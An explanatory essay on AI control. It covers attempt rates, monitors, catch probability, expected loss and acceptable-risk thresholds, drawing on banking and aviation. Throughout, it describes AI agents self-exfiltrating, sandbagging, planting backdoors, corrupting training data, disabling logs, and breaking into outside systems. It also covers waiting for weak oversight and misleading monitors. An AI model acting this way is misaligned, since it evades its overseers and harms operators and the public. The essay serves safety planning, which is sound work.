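# AI control with nonzero attempt rates: acceptable risk when failures are concentrated or diffuse

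## What it means to tolerate attempted harm

AI control is an approach to managing the risks of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions on their own rather than only answering questions. The operator, meaning the company or agency that deploys the agent, assumes that it may at some point attempt something harmful and sets up safeguards so that the attempt fails or does little damage.

The nonprofit Redwood Research coined the term "AI control" in December 2023, according to *AI Control*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Control complements the better-known idea of alignment. Alignment work tries to produce systems that do not attempt harm, while control work tries to prevent systems that do attempt it from succeeding.

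Testing a system thoroughly before use does not make this second line of defence unnecessary. CSET compares such testing to a background check on an employee, which is worth doing but cannot replace other precautions. A system can misbehave too rarely for any test to reveal it, and training meant to remove a dangerous tendency may only make it more sporadic. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also say that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks.

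It therefore helps to distinguish a model's disposition, its underlying tendency to make attempts in given circumstances, from the rate of attempts observed so far. The two can differ widely. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the AI company's assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, considers a model that must avoid detection and so does nothing noticeable for many months after release. Such a model would have an observed rate of zero but could still have a dangerous disposition. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that its earlier models were of this kind, but accepts that a clean record would not be enough to prove it.

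### The comparison with a bank

Banks have similarly long issued payment cards knowing that thieves will try to use stolen card details, even though they cannot tell in advance which payments will be fraudulent. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the British financial industry stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud (payments made by a third party without the account holder's permission) in 2025. That was 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take. Criminals took the other £703.4 million in 3.81 million cases.

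A thief's payment at the bank is an attempt, whether or not it goes through. Similarly, an AI system makes an attempt when it takes an action that would, if nothing stopped it, cause serious harm its operators have not authorized. The attempt rate, *a*, is the share of the system's tasks in which it makes an attempt.

The bank runs software that scores payments and holds back the odd ones. The AI operator's equivalent is a monitor, an automated check that reads a system's actions or reasoning and flags suspicious ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a working example, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into types) that the company built to spot a model trying to break out of a test environment. When the classifier flags an action, the software blocks that action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

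Banks also employ investigators, who take much longer over each case and can look at only a few. The equivalent in AI control is an audit, a costly process in which people or trusted tools carefully review selected actions. Operators can combine audits with automated monitoring. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) models a generic AI company, based partly on companies' own risk reports. In this model, automated monitors come first, followed by software that filters and summarises their output, and then a limited amount of human audit.

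Containment limits an AI system's access, speed and permissions to cap the harm a successful attempt can do, without having to detect the attempt. A spending limit on a card similarly caps what a thief can take before the bank notices. CSET gives the example of an agent that may propose changes to a company's code but may not make them permanent until a person has reviewed them. Containment follows the computer security rule of giving every user or program only the permissions it needs.

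The catch probability, *c*, is the chance that a given attempt is noticed and stopped before it does harm. It depends on both detection and latency, which is the time, or the number of actions, between an attempt and an effective correction. A monitor that reads each day's logs overnight might flag every attempt and still catch none of those whose harm is complete within an hour.

### Tolerating attempts and tolerating successes

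The bank tolerates attempted fraud because it does not choose how often thieves try. It also tolerates some successful fraud, which it could reduce at a cost. The finance writer Patrick McKenzie argues in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* that a merchant's head of fraud would be foolish to aim for zero. Checks that stop thieves also put off honest customers, and the only certain way to end fraud is to trust nobody. Past some point, another check costs more in lost sales than it saves in fraud losses.

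The argument depends on the size of the loss. McKenzie observes that a company selling video games or software can tolerate a good deal of fraud because it keeps most of each sale as margin, while a seller of expensive, easily resold hardware has to screen orders much more closely. An AI operator faces a comparable choice about how often to require human approval, since an agent that needs it for every step may save little work and one that never needs it may do a lot of damage.

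An AI operator that accepts some attempts at harm must still decide how many successes to accept. A company could keep an agent in service knowing that it will sometimes try to alter files it isn't authorized to change, because the file system blocks those changes. The same company might accept no realistic chance that the agent copies customer records to an outside server. Even if the agent attempted both equally often, the decision to run it would depend on what happens after each attempt.

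### Sabotage, shortcuts and mistakes

The comparison with fraud has a weakness. A thief means to steal, whereas an AI system can do serious harm in several ways, only some of which resemble theft. Take an agent that has the job of repairing a company's software:

- It might plant a hidden flaw that will let it back in later. This is deliberate sabotage.
- It might find the permitted route blocked, come across an administrator's password and use it without authority, because that finishes the job. This is a reckless shortcut.
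- It might delete a live database that it had good reason to take for a test copy. This is an honest mistake.

All of these count as attempts under the definition above if the harm would be serious, because the definition leaves out motive. Companies sometimes use different criteria. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview excludes honest mistakes and deliberate human misuse but includes harm that is an unintended side effect of a misaligned action, so it covers reckless shortcuts. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) covered sabotage that could contribute to a later catastrophe and left out lesser misbehaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and test-hardcoding (writing code that passes a test without solving the problem). Most operators would also leave those out of a count of attempts, because a single instance seldom does serious harm.

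The wider definition makes sense for two reasons. First, the owner of a deleted database has lost the same data regardless of why it was deleted. Second, motive is hard to establish. When Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises in 2026, Anthropic at first accepted the models' stated belief that the targets were simulated. After a fuller investigation, it withdrew that reading and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, though it found no goals beyond the assigned task. An operator who had classified the incidents as honest mistakes would have had to reconsider.

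Motive still matters for predicting how often attempts will succeed. A system that intends harm can wait until oversight is weak or disguise what it does, while mistakes should fall more or less at random across well-watched and poorly watched tasks. A catch probability measured on mistakes and shortcuts is therefore likely to be too high for sabotage. Shortcuts can also be hard to catch. Anthropic found that a model's own faulty reasoning could lead a monitor to conclude that no real harm was under way.

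### Expected loss

Harm from an AI system requires that the system make an attempt and that the attempt succeed. Anthropic builds its risk assessment on this division. It estimates the risk of an attempt from evidence about the model, and the risk that an attempt would succeed from evidence about monitoring and security. Putting numbers on the two parts gives a simple formula:

**expected yearly loss = *N* × *a* × *u* × *L***

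The expected annual loss from attempted harm is *N* × *a* × *u* × *L*. *N* is the number of tasks the system carries out in a year, *a* is the attempt rate, *u* is the probability that a given attempt succeeds, meaning it goes unnoticed and does its harm, and *L* is the average loss from one success. The expected number of attempts is *N* × *a*, and the expected number of successes is *N* × *a* × *u*.

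Banks use a formula with the same structure for bad loans. The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank supervision. Its 2005 paper *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* defines expected loss as the probability that a borrower defaults, times the amount outstanding at default, times the share of that amount the bank will not recover. Banks treat this loss as a cost of doing business and cover it through pricing and provisions.

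A hypothetical deployment illustrates the AI version. A company's agents carry out 1,000,000 tasks a year. The company's monitors and audits catch 90% of the agents' attempts to cause harm, and another 5% succeed. The remaining 5% go unnoticed but fail anyway, perhaps because the agent made an error or lacked a permission it needed. So *N* is 1,000,000, *c* is 0.90 and *u* is 0.05.

Suppose the attempt rate is 1%, and the agents make 10,000 attempts in a year. The company catches 9,000 of them, 500 succeed, and 500 fail without anyone noticing. That is one success for every 2,000 tasks. If each success costs $200 to fix, the expected yearly loss is $100,000. If each costs $1 million, the expected loss is $500 million, even though the agents, monitors and attempt rate are the same.

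The unnoticed failures are easy to forget because they do no harm, but they are why *u* is smaller than 1 − *c*, and they make the effect of better monitoring harder to predict. Suppose the company raises its catch probability from 90% to 95%, which means 500 more catches a year. If the extra catches come equally from attempts that would have succeeded and attempts that would have failed unnoticed, successes drop from 500 to 250. If they are all attempts that would have failed anyway, there are still 500 successes and the loss is unchanged. An operator who wants to know the loss needs to estimate *u* itself, because the catch rate alone doesn't determine it.

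Failed attempts are also hard to count in banking. UK Finance counts a case only when somebody has lost money, so the number of attempts must be larger than its 3.81 million cases. Its figure of 70p in the pound is a share of value, so it is a poor guide to the share of attempts that banks stop.

The same British data show why an operator should watch the whole product rather than one factor. Between 2018 and 2025, the number of successful card frauds rose by 44%, yet total card losses fell by 11% because the average loss per case dropped from about £256 to £158. UK Finance attributes the smaller losses per case to added security steps such as one-time passcodes, even though criminals often trick customers into handing over the codes. An AI operator can similarly reduce total harm by tightening containment, which lowers *L*, even if neither the model's disposition nor the monitor has improved.

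All four factors can change. A more capable model may be better at getting past the same defences, and CSET warns that control as currently conceived might falter against agents with highly advanced skills in hacking and strategy. An estimate of *u* therefore applies only to one model under one set of defences, and needs to be redone when either changes.

### Concentrated and diffuse failures

An average is a good guide to the harm from diffuse failures but a poor guide to the harm from concentrated ones. In a diffuse failure, each action does little harm and only the total over many actions matters. In a concentrated failure, one successful attempt, or a few in quick succession, does catastrophic or irreversible harm.

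The distinction follows one that the AI researcher Paul Christiano drew in *Low-stakes alignment*. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small set of decisions matters much, so that only the system's average behaviour counts, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Diffuse failures belong to the low-stakes setting and concentrated failures to the high-stakes one. A low-stakes situation can still be unsafe, because, as Christiano points out, it can deteriorate through a thousand small changes that nobody understands.

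The routes to harm that Anthropic examined for Mythos Preview include both kinds. One is diffuse sandbagging, in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across a large body of safety research. A single weak result would hardly matter. Another is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of the company's control and continues to operate. The company might be unable to undo even one such escape.

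Card fraud resembles the diffuse case. The average loss is small and the bank can refund it, and with millions of cases a year the total is fairly predictable. The Basel Committee separates such expected losses from the rare peaks above them, which can be very large and whose timing nobody can predict. Banks limit the chance that these peaks will ruin them by holding capital, and supervisors set the amount so that, in their model, losses have only a 0.1% chance of exceeding it in a year. An AI operator facing a concentrated failure also has to limit the chance of disaster, but is in a worse position than a bank because the capital that absorbs a financial loss cannot recover a stolen model or reverse a death.

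The average can mislead even when failures are diffuse. The Basel Committee notes that the individual risks of many small loans tend to cancel out, leaving the shared risks, such as a recession, that hit many borrowers together. Agents that run on one model also have much in common, so a change in their instructions or an unusual kind of task could prompt attempts from thousands of them in the same week. A yearly average would not show this.

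The acceptable attempt rate is the highest one that keeps risk within the operator's chosen limit. Risk is usually measured as expected harm when failures are diffuse and as the chance of catastrophe when they are concentrated. In the hypothetical deployment, 500 successful attempts a year might be tolerable if each costs $200, but a 1% attempt rate is unacceptable if any one success could be catastrophic.

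## Deciding whether one action can be catastrophic

An operator has to classify each possible failure separately as concentrated or diffuse before setting an acceptable attempt rate. One deployment can have failures of both kinds.

The harm an error can do depends as much on the setting as on the type of error. A wrong number in a draft memo wastes a few minutes of a colleague's time, but in a drug dose it can kill. For this reason, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, does not prescribe a fixed set of controls and accepts that a higher failure rate may be tolerable where the potential harm is minor.

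### Damage per decision and time to correct

Christiano divides the problem of aligning AI roughly into low-stakes decisions and catastrophes, and defines the low-stakes part with two quantities.

The first is ρ (rho), the most that any one decision can change the outcome. It is the largest difference in outcome between making a decision badly and making it well, assuming the system behaves well afterward. It includes all the decision's consequences, even harm that appears a year later.

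The second is the latency *k*, the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on what it has just done.

Suppose that circumstances change and the system starts to get every decision wrong. If it makes *k* decisions before retraining takes effect, and each does at most ρ damage, the total damage is at most ρ × *k*. Christiano calls the situation low-stakes if this product is small relative to the total value at stake. The operator can then let mistakes happen and learn from them. If the product is large, the first run of mistakes may be ruinous, and the operator has to prevent them. Christiano also gives a limit on the total loss over a long deployment, which matters for setting a rate when harm accumulates.

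Most operators did not build the model they use and can't retrain it, but they can switch it off, withdraw a permission or reverse a payment. For them, *k* can stand for the delay before any of these measures takes effect.

The calculation assumes that the correction will work, so Christiano's low-stakes setting requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. An agent that turns off its own activity log may do no direct damage and so add little to ρ, but *k* may then have no limit. An operator should therefore treat any action that could disable correction as potentially catastrophic.

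### Calculating the exposure

The hypothetical company from the previous section carries out 1,000,000 tasks a year, or about 2,740 a day. Suppose each task is a customer refund and the payment software rejects any refund above $200. Then ρ is $200, and the company's exposure depends on how long it takes to notice and stop a problem.

| Latency | Tasks before correction | Most the company can lose | Expected loss (1% attempt rate, 5% success probability) |
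|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 114 | about $23,000 | $11 |
| 1 day | 2,740 | $548,000 | $274 |
| 30 days | 82,200 | about $16.4 million | $8,220 |

The expected loss is 2,000 times smaller than the exposure, but it relies on estimates of the attempt rate and the success probability. The exposure doesn't rely on either estimate, so it would be the same even if a model with a clean record began to misuse every refund.

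If the company has $5 million in reserve, it can survive the worst possible day but not the worst possible month. With the same agents doing the same work, the deployment is therefore low-stakes if someone reconciles the accounts daily and high-stakes if they do it monthly. Detecting problems sooner is one of several ways to make a high-stakes deployment low-stakes.

Using typical figures instead of the largest possible ones underestimates the exposure. If the software allowed even a few refunds of $1 million, ρ would be $1 million and a day's exposure would be $2.74 billion, however small the average refund. A malfunctioning agent may also exceed the normal rate of 2,740 tasks a day. If the software can process refunds ten times as fast, a day's latency exposes $5.48 million.

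### How large a loss is a catastrophe

AI companies have published thresholds for the worst harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Both thresholds concern harm that the most advanced models could do to society. Most operators need a much lower one. The refund company, for example, would go bankrupt long before losing $1 billion.

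A fixed sum also takes no account of how much there was to lose. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, measure the loss against two reference points. The baseline value, V∅, is how well things would go if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is how well they would go if the course of events had nothing to do with what people want. The gap between the two represents the benefit of everything people have built up and would go on building. An agent's performance V is η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

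**V ≤ η × V⊥ + (1 − η) × V∅**

This means the agent has wiped out at least a fraction η of that gap. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves its owner worse off than having no robot would, but η is tiny in this case.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a small grid with one good spot and one bad spot. People have already moved close to the good spot and tend to keep getting closer. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that lowered the value to 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic.

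They chose the orthogonal value over the worst possible outcome because the usual worry about AI is that it will pursue some unrelated goal and do harm as a side effect. They illustrate the difference with Minecraft, a computer game about building with blocks. If a player's city turned into a random arrangement of blocks, that would already be a catastrophe, because the player would lose everything they had built. A malicious agent could do worse by building the city the player would most hate.

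The definition gives operators a sensible zero point because it compares having an agent with having none, rather than with having a perfect one. It doesn't replace ρ and *k*, because it scores expected performance over the whole course of events and doesn't measure single actions or latency. Suppose an agent in the grid example achieves a value of 9 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 0 in the other. Its expected performance is about 8.99, which is better than the baseline, so the definition doesn't count it as catastrophic despite the 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everything. An operator worried about concentrated failures should apply the scale to each possible outcome separately, asking what share of the organisation's accumulated work it would destroy.

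### Five questions

Few operators can calculate ρ exactly for every action an agent might take. They can get most of the way by asking five questions about each possible failure, in this order:

1. How much harm can one action do?
2. Can anyone undo it?
3. How many actions does the harm need?
4. How soon would anyone know?
5. Can many copies act at once?

The amount of harm comes first because irreversible actions are often trivial. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) calls all irreparable errors catastrophes, because a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. That definition suits cars and surgical robots but is too broad for office work, where an email sent to the wrong colleague is also irreparable. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating how agents handle risk, separates several things that determine the amount of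 harm, including the action's direct effect (a transfer of $500 or of $500,000), how many people or systems it affects, and how much else depends on the component it changes.

If one action can do serious harm, the next question is whether anyone can reverse it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets out criteria for automating software work, treats reversibility as the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". True reversal is less common than it looks. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for it. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the actor must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A leaked document fails the third condition even if the agent deletes every copy it can reach. A refund or a replacement may compensate for an action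 without restoring the earlier state.

Backups also have limits. In their experiments, Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, made further legitimate changes to it and then restored the saved copy. This removed the agent's edit but also erased the later work. Merging the versions instead removed the agent's edit and kept the later work when the two were in separate paragraphs, but it left overlapping edits unresolved. An agent's mistake in a busy database may therefore become harder to reverse as people keep working.

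People also disagree about what is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can use, and put 115 in the most serious of five classes. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 resulting ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were more serious. When two reviewers disagree about an action that could do great harm, an operator should use the more serious rating until someone has tested recovering from it.

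The third question separates failures that need one bad action from those that need many. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use *Z* for the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. They imagine an AI agent that does research in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, after which its operators reset the whole data centre. They assume that every bad action does as much harm as it can, and ask whether the agent could take *Z* bad actions in one run.

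Suppose such an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1% of them are bad, and successful sabotage needs 50 bad actions. An average run has 10, so if they occur at random, a single run is extremely unlikely to reach 50. If the damage carried over between runs, five average runs would be enough. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails if the agent can interfere with the resets, or if separate runs coordinate without communicating because they come from the same system. *Z* can also fall as a model becomes more capable and finds more harmful actions.

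Threats fall along a spectrum according to how many bad actions they require. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* argues that an AI could break a company's central security rules in a few actions during routine work, whereas sabotaging the company's research would usually take many. The main exception is research that produces a rare, critical output, which a few bad actions could seriously damage.

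Latency depends on how soon someone would find out about an action and how long they would then take to respond. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If a trade has to go through within a second and a review takes ten minutes, nobody can approve each trade first, and a warning afterwards can't stop it.

The last question matters because *k* has to count the actions of every copy. One agent that issues a bad refund each minute exposes the company to losses of $12,000 an hour, and 1,000 copies raise that to $12 million. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades agents' actions by how hard they are to undo and puts creating further agents in a separate class called "amplifying".

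In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model a fleet of agents built on one underlying model and find that adding agents does not reduce the risk from a common fault. The paper's parameters are illustrative, so it doesn't show how large this risk is in practice, but the result gives an operator reason to assume, when calculating exposure, that all copies could fail together.

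### Hard cases

Some failures are hard to classify because the action and the harm are far apart in time. A reader's comment on Redwood Research's post gives two examples: a batch of data that would make the next generation of models misaligned, and dangerously insecure code that rarely runs.

Suppose an agent corrupts a batch of training data three weeks before the company starts training on it. One action is enough to cause serious harm, so this is a concentrated failure. But until training begins, anyone who finds the problem can delete the batch and lose almost nothing. After training, the company can still discard the new model, though it loses the money it spent. The damage may become irreversible only once the new model is in use and doing harm. A four-day check can finish well before training starts, so the operator can let the agent keep working while the check runs. The delay is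 useful only if someone checks the data and the check can detect the corruption.

There can thus be plenty of time to prevent an irreversible harm. Nagaraj and Lee prove that nothing, including detection, can substitute for prevention against such harm, but their proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. That assumption is reasonable for a bank transfer that settles in seconds but not for data that sits unused for three weeks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers both cases, because the risks it tracks most closely must be "instantaneous or irremediable". An operator should find when the harm becomes irreversible and compare the latency with the time left until then.

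The rarely used code is more troublesome. Suppose an agent rewrites a chemical plant's emergency shutdown program, which runs about once every two years, and introduces a fault. Anyone who checks the program can restore the old version, and there may be two years to do it. But the plant gives no sign of trouble in the meantime, and the first sign may be the accident itself, so a year without problems is almost no evidence that the program works. The emergency could also happen tomorrow. This is a concentrated failure, and the safe deadline for checking the change is before it goes into service.

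Redwood Research expects such critical outputs to be fairly easy to identify. That seems right for a file named "emergency shutdown", but less so for general-purpose code that the shutdown program uses. It helps to ask, as *AURA-Eval* does, how much else depends on a component. An operator who can't answer that for some part of the software should assume the part is critical.

Many small thefts are normally a diffuse failure, which the operator can manage by watching the total. If an agent diverts refunds of up to $200 into an outside account, the company may never recover the money, but no single theft does much damage. Reaching $1 billion would take 5 million thefts, or five years of the company's entire business. Even then, the thefts might not meet the threshold in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which refers to losses from a single incident. But if thousands of copies of the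 agent could empty the company's account in an hour, before anyone looked, the operator should treat the thefts as a concentrated failure, even though no theft exceeds $200.

### When small harms add up

A low-stakes classification limits the damage done before correction, but not the total damage over the life of the deployment. Christiano's warning about a thousand small changes comes from a hypothetical world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people there didn't understand what the pieces added up to, they wouldn't know there was anything to correct. ρ would be small, but *k* would be effectively unlimited.

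The refund company could have this problem on a smaller scale. If its agents overpaid every customer by $20 and the accounts recorded the money as goodwill, the company would lose $20 million a year. That is more than it would lose in the worst possible month in the table, even though each overpayment is a tenth of the permitted maximum and would look generous rather than suspicious.

Buhl and colleagues see a similar risk in research, where an agent could make many misleading but not strictly false statements that their checks would miss. Resetting the data centre between runs reduces the risk but does not remove it. Before treating a failure as diffuse, an operator should be able to name the account, record or test that would show the growing total, and the person who will look at it.

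## Setting the acceptable rate when one action can be catastrophic

When a single successful attempt would be catastrophic, the operator must first set ε, the highest yearly probability of catastrophe it will accept. It can then calculate the acceptable attempt rate from ε, the number of tasks and the probability that an attempt succeeds.

### How other industries choose a limit

The best-known acceptable rate for catastrophic failures comes from civil aviation. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft manufacturers, a failure that would kill several people should have an average probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour. Less serious failures may be more frequent.

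The figure comes from rough arithmetic that British regulators did for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a target of one per 10 million hours for all system failures. Checking every hazard against a shared target was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and gave each an equal share. The FAA has kept the result because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

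An AI operator can divide its limit in the same way. If it accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year and has found five separate ways for one to happen, it can allow each a 1 in 50,000 chance. The limit should also cover the whole deployment, because a limit per task would let the total risk grow with every agent the operator added. Risk grows the same way in aviation, where a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year has about a 1% yearly chance of a failure whose probability is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

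The FAA applies the figure of 10⁻⁹ only to combinations of failures. For single failures, manufacturers must assume that any part can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and must design the aircraft so that the failure is not catastrophic. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) give the example of an engine that fails at the most critical point of takeoff. The manufacturer must show that the aircraft can still climb, and may not argue that the failure is improbable. They found a similar mixture of probability estimates and fixed guarantees in all five industries they examined, including nuclear power and finance.

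For an AI operator, the equivalent is to assume that the agent will make an attempt and that one safeguard, such as the monitor, will miss it. Something else then has to prevent the catastrophe.

Other regulators set stricter limits for accidents that kill more people. Under *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a policy document from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. HSE based this limit on the risk from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements.

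Regulators extend such a limit to other accidents by drawing a curve of frequency against number of deaths. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, dealt with chemical sites and assumed a slope of −1, so an accident with ten times the deaths may happen only a tenth as often. The Dutch nuclear regulator uses a steeper curve, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), and allows an accident with ten times the deaths only a hundredth as often.

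| Deaths in one accident | British limit, extended with a slope of −1 | Dutch nuclear limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |

The steeper curve treats one accident that kills 1,000 people as worse than 100 accidents that kill ten each. However, HSE moved away from explicit aversion to large accidents after research questioned it, and preferred to guide its judgements by the expected number of deaths. A practical argument for using the steeper curve for AI is that a very large accident may leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

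Regulators haven't agreed on a number. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a survey in which the acceptable probability ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. The calculations below use an ε of 1 in 10,000 a year, which is also the highest yearly risk of death that HSE would normally let an industry impose on a member of the public. That rate might suit a company whose worst case is its own bankruptcy, but it exceeds the limit on both curves in the table for an accident that could kill 1,000 people.

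It also matters who sets the acceptable rate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that in aviation the regulator, rather than the companies, decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen. An AI operator can reasonably choose its own ε for losses that fall on itself, but it has a much weaker claim to do so when strangers would bear the harm.

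### Whether such limits suit AI

Most AI developers don't state a limit of this kind. According to Ziosi and colleagues, they mainly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. A threshold might concern how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises phrases in these thresholds, such as "meaningful uplift", as too vague to enforce consistently, although they identify a real concern.

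The main objection to a numerical limit is that nobody can reliably estimate the probability being limited. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI systems fail in novel ways that engineers can't quantify the way they quantify failures of industrial control systems. An engineer can work out the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers, but a neural network has no comparable list of parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adds that an AI system can actively create paths to failure that weren't in the engineers' diagrams. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no relevant historical record for loss of control.

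Aviation practice partly supports this objection. The FAA intends its probabilities only for hazards that are "statistically controllable", and it doesn't consider it feasible to quantify flight crew errors. An AI agent that chooses its own actions seems more like a pilot than a mechanical part. For equipment such as emergency exits and lighting, the FAA can't determine the probability of the many situations that might lead to an evacuation, so it requires particular design features instead.

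*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a different problem. Safety engineers usually multiply a hazard's probability by its severity. If a model could end humanity, the severity looks infinite, and so does the product, even if the probability is negligible. The operator can avoid this calculation by setting a limit on probability, but then has to decide without it how small a chance of an unlimited loss is small enough.

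*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers are weakening risk thresholds long established for nuclear power and other dangerous technologies. On this view, AI should not be held to a lower standard because its risks are hard to estimate.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* takes a position between these. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to see the risk estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. The paper therefore recommends using limits to inform decisions but not to settle them, at least until the estimates improve. That seems right for an AI operator too. The calculation is most useful for working out what would have to be true for a deployment to be safe enough, because the operator often has no good reason to believe it.

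### From the limit to an attempt rate

The chance that a given task ends in catastrophe is the attempt rate times the success probability, *a* × *u*, so the chance that it doesn't is 1 − *a* × *u*. If the tasks are independent, the chance of getting through all *N* of them safely is that number multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is whatever remains:

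**P(catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − *a* × *u*)^*N***

When the result is small, it is very close to *N* × *a* × *u*. Setting that equal to ε and solving for *a* gives the acceptable rate:

**acceptable *a* = ε / (*N* × *u*)**

For the hypothetical company, with ε at 1 in 10,000, the acceptable attempt rate is 0.0001 / (1,000,000 × 0.05), or 2 × 10⁻⁹ per task. That is one attempt in 500 million tasks, or one every 500 years. Since one attempt in 20 succeeds, the company would expect one catastrophe every 10,000 years.

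The 1% attempt rate from the earlier example is 5 million times too high. To make it acceptable by improving the defences alone, the company would have to reduce *u* from 5% to one success in 100 million attempts. It is hard to imagine evidence that would justify such a figure, or tests that would show a model's attempt rate to be as low as 2 × 10⁻⁹.

The permitted number of attempts a year is ε / *u*, or 0.002 in this case, and doesn't depend on the number of tasks, so a company that doubles its workload has to halve its attempt rate per task to stay within the limit. Restricting dangerous permissions raises the acceptable rate. If only 1,000 of the million tasks give an agent any way to cause a catastrophe, *N* is 1,000 and the acceptable rate for those tasks is 2 × 10⁻⁶.

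An operator should also allow for uncertainty in *u*. If the evidence is consistent with anything from 2% to 20%, the cautious choice is 20%, which lowers the acceptable rate to one attempt every 2,000 years. The FAA similarly expects manufacturers to handle imprecise failure rates conservatively. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin for the same reason, though Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out.

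### Stopping at the first catch

So far we have assumed that the company carries on as normal after catching an attempt. Suppose instead that it shuts down the deployment the first time it catches one.

Each attempt can now end in one of three ways. It succeeds, with probability *u*. The company catches it, with probability *c*, and the deployment ends. Or it fails unnoticed, with probability 1 − *u* − *c*, and the agents carry on working. A catastrophe happens if the first attempt succeeds, or if the first fails unnoticed and the second succeeds, and so on:

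**P(success before a catch) = *u* + (1 − *u* − *c*) × *u* + (1 − *u* − *c*)² × *u* + … = *u* / (*u* + *c*)**

In the example, of every 100 attempts, the company catches 90, five succeed, and five fail unnoticed and change nothing. The chance that an attempt succeeds before the company catches one and shuts the agents down is therefore 5 in 95, or about 5.3%. This is a maximum, because the year may end before either happens.

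| Attempt rate | Average attempts in a full year | Chance of catastrophe if the company never stops | Chance if it stops at the first catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.002 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 39% | 5.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | almost 100% | 5.3% |

Stopping the deployment makes little difference when attempts are extremely rare, but a large difference when they are common. At a 1% attempt rate, an attempt would either succeed or end the deployment after about 105 tasks on average, which would take the agents just under an hour.

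The 5.3% applies only to a model that makes attempts. To get the overall risk, the operator multiplies it by the probability that the model is disposed to make them. If that probability is 10%, the overall risk is at most about 0.5%.

This is the best case for tolerating attempts. The operator needs only the ratio of *u* to *c*, which it can estimate by testing its own defences. It doesn't need the attempt rate, which is the hardest quantity to establish. Frequent attempts also expose the model early.

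Even so, 5.3% is more than 500 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. Multiplying by a 10% chance that the model is disposed to make attempts still leaves the risk about 50 times too high. To get within the limit, the company would need to be about 99.8% sure that the model would never make an attempt. If it instead kept the 10% estimate and the 90% catch probability, it would have to reduce successes from one attempt in 20 to about one in 1,100.

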